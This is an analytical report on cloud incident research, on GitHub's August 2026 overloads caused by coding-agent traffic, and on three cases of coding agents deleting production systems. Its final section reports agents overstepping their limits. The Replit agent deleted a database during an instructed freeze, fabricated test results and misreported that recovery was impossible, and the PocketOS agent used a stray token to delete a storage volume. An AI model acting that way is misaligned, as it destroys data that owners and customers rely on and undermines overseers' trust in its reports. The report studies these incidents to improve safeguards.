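Internal records avoid part of this problem because they include incidents that never made the news. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) uses internal records from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. It covers all 112 high-severity incidents between March and September 2018 whose root cause was a software bug. These made up about 40% of high-severity incidents, which implies a total of around 280.

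The largest group, 31% of the bugs, involved fault handling. Sometimes a component hung without being detected. Other times an error handler ignored the error, overreacted to it or had a bug of its own. Overreaction made up 35% of the cases involving handlers, or at most about 11% of the bugs and 4% of all severe incidents. Another 21% of the bugs were mismatches in data format. For instance, a service that used to return an empty list when a search found nothing might start returning an error, which breaks clients that expect the list. Timing bugs made up 13%, and many were races between machines over stored settings or tables, like the one between DynamoDB's DNS Enactors.

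Microsoft's testing tools bias these figures by removing many kinds of bug before release. The researchers suggest this is one reason they saw so few configuration errors, which are common elsewhere.

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers incidents of all causes, but only in one service, Microsoft Teams. It assigns a single root cause to each of 152 severe incidents. According to Satarin's slides on the study (2023), code bugs caused 27% of the incidents and failures of other services caused 16%, and both kinds took longer to detect than the rest. Some of the more specific findings rest on very few cases. For example, dependency failures make up 42% of the incidents that monitoring could not have detected, but that is only three incidents out of seven. The researchers also excluded roughly 35% of incidents because these lacked a complete written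 review. If engineers are less likely to complete reviews for certain kinds of failure, those kinds are under-represented.

In both studies, engineers usually restored service without fixing the underlying fault. They did so in 56% of the bug incidents at Azure and 79% of all incidents at Teams, where the most common remedies were rolling back a change and altering the infrastructure.

### Systems that each work as specified

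Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, looked for failures in which every system did what its own specification required. In one Google outage, a monitor that was no longer in use reported that the company's User-ID system was using zero resources. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the User-ID system's quota, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. In an ordinary dependency failure, one system is down and another can't cope without it, but here the monitoring and quota systems were both running and interpreted the zero differently.

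The researchers read 55 public incident reports: all 15 that AWS had published, and 20 recent ones each from Google and Azure. They judged that 11 of the incidents, or 20%, were failures of this kind. These lasted from 10 minutes to 19 hours, and eight damaged other services too. Even if the 55 incidents were a random sample, the sample is so small that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 32%. The reports also contained so little detail that the researchers had to rely on their judgement.

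For more detail, the researchers collected 120 such failures from the bug trackers of seven open-source data systems. About half involved mismatched assumptions about data, and a third involved configuration or monitoring. In one, a data-processing program called Flink requested containers to run its work from YARN, which allocates computing capacity. Flink repeated its request every half second. When YARN took longer than that to respond, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again and added more, until it had requested over 4,000 and overloaded YARN. This works like a retry storm, except that no request had failed. In another case, Spark, also a data-processing program, reported success for jobs that had failed on YARN.

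The 120 cases include no metastable failures. The researchers think this is because operators rarely report capacity and load problems to a program's developers, so the absence doesn't show that metastable failures are rare. Silent failures are probably under-represented too, because crashes are much easier to notice. Ordinary testing does little to catch either kind, since only 6% of Spark's integration tests cover its interaction with other systems.

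### Bugs in retry code

*If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (Stoica, Sethi and colleagues, 2024) examines 70 bugs in the retry code of eight open-source programs. The researchers found the bugs by searching bug trackers for words such as "retry" and "resubmit", and sorted them by which decision the code got wrong.

| Decision | Bugs | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| whether to retry | 25 | retrying a permission error, or giving up on a temporary one |
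| when and how often to retry | 23 | no delay (10 bugs) or a missing or faulty cap (13 bugs) |
| how to retry | 22 | leaving behind half-finished work from the first attempt |

Some of the mistakes are tiny. One storage program stopped retrying only when the number of attempts exactly equalled the configured maximum, so it retried forever if the maximum was negative.

Backoff and retry budgets mainly address the middle group, which makes up a third of the bugs. They would not make a program clean up after its first attempt or stop it from retrying a cancelled task. Developers also seldom test retries, which were the subject of at most 0.5% of the programs' unit tests.

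The keyword search missed bugs whose reports used other words. More importantly, nobody knows how much retry code worked correctly or how many of the 70 bugs led to an outage. The study therefore shows which mistakes are typical but not how often retries cause outages.

### What a single cause leaves out

The table compares the two studies that counted all kinds of cause. Percentages in the first column are of outages rather than labels, and they add up to more than 100% because an outage could have several causes.

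| Cause | Gunawi and colleagues, 242 public outages | Ghosh and colleagues, 152 Teams incidents |
|---|---|---|
| software bug | 21% | 27% |
| upgrade or deployment | 22% | 13% |
| network | 21% | 11%, including databases |
| configuration | 14% | 13% |
| failure of another service | 12% | 16% |
| overload | 13% | no such category |
| human error | 6% | no such category |

In both studies, no single cause dominates, and configuration and other services each play a part in roughly one incident in seven. Neither study has a category for cascades. A retry storm that follows a bad deployment would probably count as a deployment error in the Teams study, and the figures would not show the loop that prolonged it. The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026 happened only because a software defect, reduced capacity and high load coincided, and failover then spread it. A researcher limited to one label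 would probably have chosen "code bug". Gunawi and colleagues' method records more of what happened because it allows more than one label. For example, they labelled an Amazon outage of April 2011 as both configuration and load, because a configuration mistake led servers to overload the storage system by copying data all at once.

The recorded cause of an outage depends on the classification rules as well as on what happened. Gupta quotes estimates that human error causes as much as 85% of data centre outages, against 6% in the table. Data centres fail in different ways from internet services, but much of the difference probably comes from the classification rules, since Gunawi and colleagues counted human error only if a source mentioned it. *Incidents*, a practitioner's study of several hundred failures in 2018, sorts them by "trigger" and avoids the term "root cause". That is more accurate,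 but a count of triggers does not show what kept a failure going.

Papers also sometimes misquote these figures. Tang and colleagues cite the 21% for data-format problems as a share of all Azure incidents, but it is a share of those caused by bugs. The share of all incidents is about 8%. Nearly 80% of all Teams incidents ended without a code or configuration fix, but *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps* applies that figure only to incidents caused by code or configuration bugs.

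### Sorting incident reports with language models

Most of these studies cover only a few hundred incidents because researchers read the reports by hand. *AutoARTS* (Dogga, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) adds that manual labels are error-prone and that a single root cause can't capture everything that contributed to an incident. Individual teams' lists of causes were ambiguous and incomplete, so the paper introduces a shared hierarchy based on thousands of Azure incidents, along with tools to help with labelling.

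In *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a language model to predict the category of an incident's root cause from diagnostic data. Its accuracy reached 76.6% on a year of incidents at Microsoft. Models have improved greatly since then, so accuracy could probably be much higher now, but public reports contain much less information than Microsoft's internal data.

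Accuracy of that order can help an engineer who checks the answer, but it can badly distort a count of something rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 reports describe a cascade, and a model classifies 77% of cascades and 77% of other incidents correctly. It finds about 38 of the 50 real cascades and wrongly adds about 218 others, so cascades appear to make up 26% of the total. If researchers know the error rates from a sample checked by hand, they can correct for them:

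true share = (measured share − 0.23) / (0.77 − 0.23)

With a measured share of 25.7%, the correction gives back the original 5%. But it is fragile, because an error of one percentage point in the measured share changes the result by almost two points. The human labels used as the standard must also be right.

Language models can also look for faults in the code before an outage happens. In tests by Stoica and colleagues, GPT-4 reported 139 problems with the timing or number of retries, of which 79 were real. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) injects faults into distributed systems and links their effects to find cascades that would sustain themselves. Such tools can show that a system is vulnerable, but not how often the weakness causes an outage.

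Recent incident studies have not settled how often these mechanisms appear either. *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis* (Aldea, 2025) still describes the research as fragmented and narrow. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What makes production incidents in GenAI services different from traditional cloud incidents?* summarises a study which found that engineers detect incidents in generative AI services later and take longer to resolve them. This matters for agents, which depend on such services, but the finding is about how long failures last, not how many cascade.

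### Why public reports over-represent large cascades

Even perfect labels can't correct for unpublished incidents. Cloud providers are sometimes very open about their failures, but according to Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis* (2019), they more often say little, and some don't admit to an outage at all. They tend to explain incidents that customers everywhere noticed, and a cascade is one of the main ways a small fault grows that large. Microsoft handles more than 100,000 service alerts a month, according to Genkin's *The Future of AI* (2025). Most alerts never become outages, but the number gives an idea of how much trouble is resolved out of public view.

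Let c be the true share of cascades among a company's serious incidents, and suppose the company is r times as likely to publish a report on a cascade as on any other incident. The share of cascades among its public reports is then

c × r / (c × r + 1 − c)

If c is 2% and r is 25, cascades make up 34% of the public reports. The same formula can also estimate the true share from the public one. Tang and colleagues found that 20% of public incidents were failures between systems that each worked as specified. If companies are ten times as likely to publish a report on such a failure as on any other incident, the true share is about 2.4%. Nobody has measured r, so 2.4% is no more reliable an estimate than 20%.

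In the survey by Huang and colleagues, metastable failures were far more common among major AWS outages than among all the public reports searched, which fits this pattern. Part of the difference may be because AWS's reports are more detailed, which makes a sustaining effect easier to recognise.

To get a better estimate, a company would have to draw incidents at random from its internal records, including incidents that engineers stopped early, and note what started each one and what kept it going. The Microsoft studies come closest, but they covered only severe incidents and did not record what kept them going. An outside body could also collect the data. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) notes that public agencies evaluate the safety of cars, but there is no standard evaluation of the reliability of cloud services. Some people in the data centre industry have called for mandatory reporting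 of outages, but Uptime Institute thought in 2019 that this was unlikely.

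## GitHub, 2026: traffic from coding agents and three overloads in one month

GitHub, Microsoft's site where programmers store and work on code, publishes monthly reports on its incidents, including many that would be too small for AWS's public summaries. The 2026 reports cover a period when coding agents sharply increased the site's traffic. GitHub had three serious overloads within three weeks in August 2026.

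### How fast the traffic grew

In October 2025, GitHub began carrying out a plan to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, the company clearly had to design for thirty times its current scale. GitHub (2026) said the main reason was agent-driven development, which had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

A commit is a saved set of changes to a project's code. In April, programmers and agents were making 1.4 billion commits a month on GitHub. By August the figure was 2.9 billion, according to *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026), by GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov. Commits therefore grew by about 20% a month, doubling every 3.8 months. At that rate, traffic would use up a tenfold increase in capacity in a little over a year, and a thirtyfold increase in about 19 months.

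Other published figures also show steep growth but differ on its size. Willison (2026) quotes GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, who counted 1 billion commits in 2025 and 275 million a week in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required extra 4 million CPU* reports 7.4 billion a month in October 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. That would mean about 1.2 billion in October 2025 alone, more than Daigle's total for the whole year. Either GitHub counts commits in more than one way or one of the figures is mislabeled.

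Gergely obtained data from GitHub in the spring showing that its load had grown about 3.5 times over two years, and asked why other companies were coping when GitHub was not. Many services survive growth like that, but much of GitHub's increase came in the last few months, and it had already installed as much hardware as the power supply in its data centres allowed. It also had to absorb the new traffic while moving to Azure, which carried 12% of its load in May and about 58% in August.

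### What one pull request sets off

A pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project. When someone opens one, GitHub reads the files from storage, checks whether the changes conflict with other work and applies the project's approval rules. It also notifies people, updates the search system and sends webhooks, which are automatic messages to other programs. The pull request may also start GitHub Actions, which runs jobs such as tests on machines called runners. Fedorov lists twelve parts of the system that one pull request can involve, including shared caches and databases.

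Extra capacity in one part of the system doesn't help if another has reached its limit, and one slow database can delay several products. An agent trying to fix a failing test may also submit several commits to the same pull request, and each one can start the tests again. In 2025, GitHub Actions ran for 1 billion minutes a week. Daigle said in April 2026 that it had reached 2.1 billion minutes partway through the week.

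### 6 August: a routine deployment

The first August outage began at 15:22 UTC, when engineers released a new version of the service that turns incoming events into Actions jobs (GitHub, 2026). Replacing the service's pods, its running copies, briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic moved to the other sites and pushed them past their limits. Sidecars, the helper programs that handle each pod's network traffic, ran short of processing power and memory and restarted, and errors spread to caches, DNS and APIs in several clusters.

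Engineers returned to the old version and confirmed that the new code was not at fault. Hochstein argues in *GitHub has another tough day* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that a deployment changes how a system behaves even if the code is perfect, because fewer copies are available during the deployment.

Traffic growth can suddenly make a routine deployment dangerous. Suppose each deployment takes a tenth of a service's pods out of use for a few minutes. If the service normally runs at 70% of capacity, the load on the remaining pods rises to 78%, and nobody notices. If traffic grows until the service normally runs at 92%, the same deployment raises the load to 102%. If traffic grew as fast as GitHub's commits, the rise from 70% to 92% would take about six weeks.

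The core services recovered by 17:00, after engineers added capacity and held back work triggered by webhooks. But according to IncidentHub's *The August 6, 2026 GitHub Actions Outage* (2026), GitHub did not mark Actions as mitigated until 00:05. This was mainly because an old bug assigned runners jobs that GitHub had already revoked. The runners got stuck retrying these jobs and did not pick up valid ones.

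GitHub calls the result a "self-amplifying backlog". Suppose 1,000 runners each take ten minutes to finish a job, for a total of 100 jobs a minute, and 80 new jobs arrive each minute. If 300 runners get stuck, the rest complete only 70 jobs a minute and the queue grows. If customers then cancel some of the waiting jobs, those jobs may cause more runners to get stuck. GitHub doesn't explain why the jobs had been revoked, but long waits are a plausible reason.

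Retries at GitHub sustained the overload by tying up the machines that should have been doing the work, whereas in the DynamoDB outage of 2015 they multiplied the load on a struggling service. A retry budget would not necessarily have freed a stuck runner. The runners needed a rule for giving up on a job, and engineers eventually deployed a change that stopped runners from trying to acquire invalid jobs. The engineers also had to raise some internal rate limits that were slowing the recovery.

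### 17 August: saturated load balancers and a retry bug

The second outage lasted from 13:28 to 21:15 UTC. Pulsetic's *GitHub Status · History · Incident #6470* (2026) reproduces GitHub's full root-cause analysis, which describes this sequence:

1. Traffic reached a new peak, and a sidecar reached the limit on how many requests it could handle at once. Autoscaling should have added copies, but its policy monitored the main service's limits and ignored the sidecar's.
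2. Requests backed up until four load balancer nodes in the Central US data centre had no network flows left. Flows are the connections a machine can keep track of at one time.
3. Many services check users' identities through those nodes, so authentication became slow or failed. At the peak, about 20% of web and API requests failed, as did about half of the downloads of archives and raw files.
4. Retries within GitHub's own systems put more load on the load balancers.

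Engineers moved some traffic to Northern Virginia, then paused the load-balancing program on all four nodes at once. Service improved immediately, and most products had recovered by 16:36. The pause probably helped because the saturated nodes had been accepting connections they could not serve, and that traffic then went to nodes that could serve it.

Copilot, GitHub's AI coding assistant, took until 21:02 to recover fully. Programs that use Copilot must first get a token, a temporary credential, from the Copilot Token Service. Slow replies from one internal endpoint triggered a previously unknown bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, that could turn a single failed token operation into many more requests. Traffic to the token service rose from 7,000–9,000 requests a second to 70,000–100,000.

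GitHub's estimate of a roughly tenfold increase is consistent with these figures. The midpoints give a factor of 10.6, and the extremes give a range of about 8 to 14. A client that makes at most four attempts per request can only quadruple its traffic, so this bug either bypassed any such cap or combined with retries in other layers. GitHub is the only source for the numbers, but it reported in its status updates that evening that Copilot still worked in GitHub's command-line tool and its own app, as one would expect if the fault was in a different client.

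Engineers couldn't repair VS Code on users' computers during the outage, so they blocked token requests at the load balancers and returned error 403, which means access is forbidden and gives a client no reason to try again. They also reduced retries at GitHub's gateways, then let the blocked traffic back in one site at a time.

Judging by the recovery times, the VS Code bug probably played a smaller part in the outage than the headline of Techzine's *GitHub outage escalates due to a bug in VS Code* implies. The outage started with the sidecar. The bug prolonged Copilot's trouble by more than four hours, but most other services had recovered by then.

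### Was it a shortage of capacity?

Fedorov wrote that no code or configuration change had caused either of the first two outages and that both were "capacity failures at their core". jmason.ie's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026) points out that this doesn't match the root-cause analysis, which gives a misconfigured autoscaling policy as the cause. The post also interprets Fedorov as blaming Azure, but he wrote that GitHub itself had failed to scale critical components in time.

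Fedorov's statement can be literally true if the policy was already wrong before that day, but it is misleading because it suggests that GitHub mainly needed more hardware. Spare servers would not have helped the sidecar if the automation never used them.

In Surfing Complexity's *Tough days at GitHub, a continuing series* (2026), Hochstein accepts the autoscaling explanation but finds it incomplete. GitHub's analysis appears to describe a single sidecar filling up, which would be surprising. It doesn't explain how that sidecar was connected to the load balancers or how engineers found the cause. That day, Hochstein saw the status page alternate between announcements that GitHub had identified the problem and reports of new trouble. This suggests that the problem was hard to diagnose, perhaps because authentication was failing even though authentication traffic did not seem to have risen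 first.

### 26 August: a database without a circuit breaker

The third outage began at 15:11 UTC and lasted 2 hours and 50 minutes. A burst of events arrived during the daily peak, when a database that Actions depends on was already close to its limit. The burst saturated the database's primary, which accepts all new data, and the service that assigns work to runners fell behind.

Engineers made a replica the new primary, which helped only briefly. The new primary probably received the same flood of writes, although Hochstein notes in *Quick thoughts on GitHub Actions Aug 26 incident* (Surfing Complexity, 2026) that GitHub doesn't explain what went wrong. GitHub already had throttles to limit incoming work, but they were set about 10% too high. If a database can handle 1,000 writes a second and the throttle lets through 1,100, the queue grows by 6,000 writes a minute.

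Lower limits and restarts brought the core service back by 15:45. Engineers then raised the limits gradually until 17:22 because they now knew the old settings were unsafe. The queue was clear at 17:40. GitHub had no automatic circuit breaker to reduce incoming work when the database first showed signs of stress, so engineers had to set and adjust the limits during the outage. A circuit breaker could have acted before much of the backlog built up. GitHub had already finished several improvements to this part of Actions and was deploying them when the overload began.

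| Outage | What reached its limit | What delayed recovery | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 August | service that creates Actions jobs | runners retrying revoked jobs | 10 hours 42 minutes |
| 17 August | a sidecar, then four load balancers | retries from gateways and VS Code | 7 hours 47 minutes |
| 26 August | database primary | throttles set too high | 2 hours 50 minutes |

### What agents contributed

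The evidence that agents raised demand is fairly strong. GitHub can see its own traffic, and growth accelerated as coding agents spread. But the published totals don't separate agents' commits from people's, so they don't show how much of the growth came from agents. GitHub sells coding agents, so it has a reason to advertise their popularity, but also a reason not to blame them for outages. Other automated traffic contributed to the problems too. Scraping attacks hampered the recovery on 17 August, and GitHub suspected a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, when its search system became overloaded in April.

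The extra demand used up the spare capacity that normally makes a deployment or a busy afternoon harmless. In that sense, agents helped cause the August outages. The same number of requests from people could have caused the same overloads, but human programmers would have been very unlikely to double their output in four months.

GitHub does not report that any agent decided to retry. The loops on 17 August were in its gateways and in VS Code, and the fault on 6 August was in the system that assigns jobs to runners, all of which are ordinary software. On 17 August a language model probably could not have decided whether to retry, because Copilot's clients need a token before they can reach a model. Some of the failed token requests may have come from agents' sessions, but the editor's code repeated them.

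Two smaller incidents that month affected agents directly. On 20 August, a regional database failure delayed the status and results of tasks run by Copilot's cloud agent. At least 54 organisations saw long delays, although the tasks finished. A program that treated a late status as a failure could have started the same task again. On 27 August, an outside provider had trouble serving Kimi K3, one of the models available in Copilot, and more than half of the requests to the model failed at the peak. Requests that let Copilot choose the model went to a different one and kept working.

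### Repairs

After the first two outages, GitHub began applying consistent retry limits, retry budgets and variable timeouts to calls between its services. It is correcting the autoscaling policies to cover sidecars, changing deployments so that they don't reduce capacity, and adding the missing circuit breaker for Actions. It also plans to limit how often services query the database primary when a replica has fallen behind, because those queries add load to a primary that may already be overloaded.

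Limits on calls between GitHub's services do not control programs on customers' machines. GitHub can ask for a fix to VS Code, but users have to install it, and other companies write many of the agents that call GitHub's APIs. GitHub therefore also needs a way to reject excess requests when they arrive. It has been adding such controls at the edge of its network and used some in August.

Another repair shows how quickly growth can use up new headroom. GitHub moved a third of the jobs on one crowded Actions cluster to spare capacity, which cut the peak processor use of its cache from 98% to 80%. The company estimated that this added three months of headroom, and going from 80% to 100% in that time means growth of about 8% a month. If the cache's load instead grew as fast as commits did between April and August, the headroom would last about five weeks. The cache's load may not grow as fast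 as commits, but GitHub describes the change as a temporary measure.

More broadly, Hochstein argues that companies put too much effort into preventing the last incident and too little into preparing for unfamiliar ones. GitHub's list for 17 August supports this, since nearly every item addresses something that failed that day. The lists for the other two outages are better because they include plans to clear backlogs and release stuck jobs faster, whatever the trigger. Repairs can also cause new incidents. GitHub (2026) reported that work to fix an incident on 5 May introduced the configuration error that triggered another the next day.

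### Availability since August

The monthly number of incidents fell from July to September but rose again in October. GitHub (2026) reported eight in July, and there were five in August. Oleksy (2026) counted two in September and eight in October in the *GitHub availability report* for each month. These counts are a poor measure of harm, because August had fewer incidents than July but included the three overloads. GitHub also promised in April to post small incidents as well as large ones on its status page, which could raise the counts even if service does not get worse.

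Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts on GitHub's Sept 23 incident*, explains that one of September's incidents began when planned maintenance failed on a database primary and automation promoted a replica to replace it. Several other replicas could not resume copying data, so the database lost capacity and apparently could not handle the load. API errors lasted three hours. More spare capacity might have prevented the outage, although traffic growth did not trigger it.

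On 5 October, Actions jobs were delayed for more than three and a half hours. Network Incidents' *GitHub outage, 5 Oct 2026, explained* (2026) summarises GitHub's account. A partial network failure cut some connections between the service that assigns jobs and its databases. The service waited for each broken call to time out, and the waiting calls piled up until it ran out of memory. Jobs then shifted to a healthy region, which didn't have enough capacity for them and began to fail too. Meanwhile, runners that had received no work for several minutes shut down as designed, and their replacements were slow to start. For about 90 minutes, most jobs on GitHub's own runners took more than five minutes to start.

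The failover spread the overload to a second region, much as failover did among Microsoft's gateways a month later. GitHub is now preparing the job-assignment service for sudden increases in load from other regions and working to detect partial network failures faster. Actions, Copilot, Pages and webhooks failed again on 11 November, according to APIStatus.watch's *GitHub outage on Nov 11, 2026* (2026), but GitHub said it had mitigated the problem within about 20 minutes.

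## Coding agents with the power to change production systems

Coding agents strained GitHub by sending it more work, but they did not run its servers. Some companies also let agents change production systems, which serve real customers. In three widely reported cases between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent deleted something people were using.

### Kiro at AWS, December 2025

In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported the first of these cases to involve a large cloud provider, citing four people familiar with it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the article. AWS engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" (the setup a service runs on), and a customer-facing system was interrupted for 13 hours.

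In a public rebuttal, Amazon blamed a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). Only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, was affected, and Amazon said no customer had asked about the interruption.

In both accounts, AWS's cost tools failed in December while an engineer with too much access was using an AI tool. Amazon later made a colleague's review mandatory for production access, which implies that it had not always been required. The table shows where the accounts differ.

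| Point | *Financial Times* | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro's part | chose to delete the environment | AI was involved by "coincidence" |
| Source of the access | AWS gave AI tools the operator's own permissions | the engineer's role was broader than expected |
| Approval | nobody had to approve the change | Kiro asks before acting by default |
| Length | 13 hours | "brief" |
| Second incident | an outage involving Amazon Q Developer | nothing else affected AWS |

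Amazon's statement does not address the deletion or the 13 hours, so the newspaper's sources are the only evidence for either. The dispute over the second incident is only about where in Amazon it happened. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place outside AWS.

Amazon's figure of one region in 39 may understate the loss for customers in China. Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer was down for AWS's entire mainland China partition, which has two regions.

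An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue". Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, and the role limited how much damage was possible. But if the newspaper's sources are right, Kiro decided to delete the environment when an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair, so both the role and Kiro's decision were necessary for the outage.

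Amazon added that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Even if agents make no more mistakes per action than people do, they take many more actions. Suppose an engineer runs 20 commands a day on production systems, and one command in 100,000 is disastrous. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 7%. For an agent with the same error rate that makes 1,000 tool calls a day, the chance is 97%.

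Mandatory review would help, but nobody can review everything an agent does. At 30 seconds each, approving 1,000 calls a day would take more than eight hours, and a reviewer working at that pace will soon approve calls without reading them. Review has to be reserved for the few calls that can destroy something. The Stack notes that AWS did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether its review rule covers access by an agent.

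An agent can also contribute to an outage without any permissions of its own. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping website had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026. Amazon said only one involved AI. In that case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting about the incidents. The deletion is a reason to doubt Amazon's count, but it doesn't show that the original wording was correct.

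### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells an agent that writes and runs software for people who may not be programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, had told the agent to change nothing (a code freeze), but it deleted his production database. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* records that he had repeated the instruction several times and that the agent also fabricated test results and other data.

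The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried it and it worked, according to his post, which LatestLY reproduces. The post is dated 18 July, the same date the database gives for the incident, so recovery apparently took less than a day. If he had believed the agent, recovery would have taken longer, and he might have given up on data that still existed.

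Replit's agent was doing development work, yet it could write to the production database. The freeze was text in a conversation, and no software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. According to Fortune (2025), the company responded by automatically separating development databases from production ones, improving its rollback system and adding a planning-only mode. The separation is the strongest of these measures because it works even if the agent misunderstands or ignores its instructions.

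### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was working in staging, the test environment, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. This required an API token, a key that proves to a service that a request is authorised. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task and deleted the volume with a single API call. According to Crane, the whole thing took nine seconds.

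Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete anything. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that the token covered everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, for a single workspace or project, but its website did not make clear which to choose. Crane says that customers could not limit a token by type of operation, and the ordinary tokens that Abdelwahab lists differ only in which workspaces or projects they cover. The company's web addresses would normally be managed in the production project, and a token for that project would probably still have been able to delete the production volume. Only a token limited to staging, or to web addresses, would have stopped the agent.

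Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation. The same deletion through the dashboard would have been reversible for 48 hours. The API documentation included a warning that such deletions were permanent. Another customer lost a volume on 13 April, and in *Postgress volume lost* a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Railway's chief executive later said the agent had called an old part of the API that lacked the delay. The missing delay was less dangerous when fixed scripts that someone had written and tested made the API calls.

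The ordinary backups were in the same volume and disappeared with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday people arrived to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of the bookings. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway also kept off-site disaster backups, but more than 30 hours after the deletion it still had not told Crane whether it could recover the data. Leib reports that Railway's chief executive contacted Crane on Sunday and that the data was back within 30 minutes. The outage lasted about two days. Abdelwahab says that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface. As at SaaStr, the data survived, but the people who needed it had been misinformed about what they could recover.

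When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane treats this as a confession. The answer is useful as a list of the rules in the agent's prompt, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes such an answer afterwards to fit the question and the conversation so far. Records of the tool calls are better evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's agent claimed to have "panicked instead of thinking", but the same agent had been wrong about the rollback.

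### One destructive step, or a cascade?

| | Kiro | Replit | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | an engineer's role, broader than intended | access to production from development | a token for the whole account |
| Action | deleted and recreated an environment | deleted a database | deleted a storage volume |
| Missing check | a second person's approval | any enforcement of the freeze | confirmation or delay in the API |
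| Backups | not public | survived | lost with the volume, except off-site copies |
| Recovery | 13 hours | apparently under a day | about two days |

None of the three incidents was a cascading failure in the way the DynamoDB and Microsoft outages were. In each, one destructive step did nearly all the damage, and there is no sign of a feedback loop. PocketOS comes closest because the loss spread to the rental companies, but it spread no further, and their problems did not make PocketOS's worse. The backups were lost in a correlated failure, because they were on the same volume as the data they were meant to protect.

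The PocketOS case does resemble a cascade in one way, because the response to a small fault did far more harm than the fault itself. The fault was a credential mismatch in a test system, which alone would have delayed somebody by a few minutes.

It also shows that an agent can do more damage than its owner's intended limits on access would suggest, because this agent could use any key it could read. To find out the worst an agent can do, a company therefore has to search the files on the machine where the agent runs, as well as the agent's own settings. Railway now recommends a connection for agents that leaves no tokens on disk, gives short-lived access to chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools. A safe set of tools doesn't stop an agent from using a forgotten token in a nearby file, so Abdelwahab's claim that this connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong.

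A velocity limit, such as the caps AWS and Cloudflare adopted, would not have helped PocketOS, because the agent deleted only one volume. Delayed deletion would have helped, because Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the loss and could have undone the deletion. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to its API and applied a delay to backups. A delay does not prevent an outage, though, since the database is unavailable until someone restores it. It also fails if the agent has permission to skip the waiting period.

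Crane's main proposal is to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to the owner. This can stop the deletion before it does any harm, but like all approvals, it depends on what the approver notices. PocketOS's owner would have had to notice that the message named a production volume, and a persuasive argument from the agent for the deletion could make that less likely.

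### The case for agents on call

According to the employees who spoke to the *Financial Times*, engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. PocketOS's agent was also trying to fix a problem. These cases are therefore relevant to the larger proposal to let agents respond first when a production system fails.

Companies usually have engineers take turns being on call to answer alerts, day and night. *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (Tane, 2026) argues that this arrangement exists to ration human attention. Engineers set alert thresholds high because waking someone is disruptive, so they ignore early signs such as a queue slightly longer than usual. Agents make attention plentiful, so a team could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty. An agent could investigate every alert, fix what it can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already collected.

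Tane is more cautious about changes than his title suggests. He wants most investigations to end in a pull request that explains the cause and the proposed fix, for an engineer to accept or reject. He recommends that teams start with their noisiest alert, give the agent read access only, and compare its conclusions with their own for two weeks. He is building a product for this work, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

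Anthropic already uses its model Claude as first responder when the systems that test and release its code fail. According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, the model reads every relevant alert and applies a file of criteria to decide whether the problem can wait until morning or someone has to be woken. It also suggests better rules after watching a new service for a few days. The example shows that a company will rely on an agent for the first of Tane's steps, although Anthropic sells Claude, and a wrong decision about an alert is easier to correct than a deleted database.

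Pull requests are poorly suited to some outages. In the studies of incidents at Azure and Teams, engineers usually restored service without fixing the underlying fault. During an overload, they need to cut traffic or restart servers within minutes, and a correct code change may come too late. Requiring approval for an agent's actions keeps a person on call, but letting it act without approval means giving it permission to restart, delete or redirect parts of a live system.

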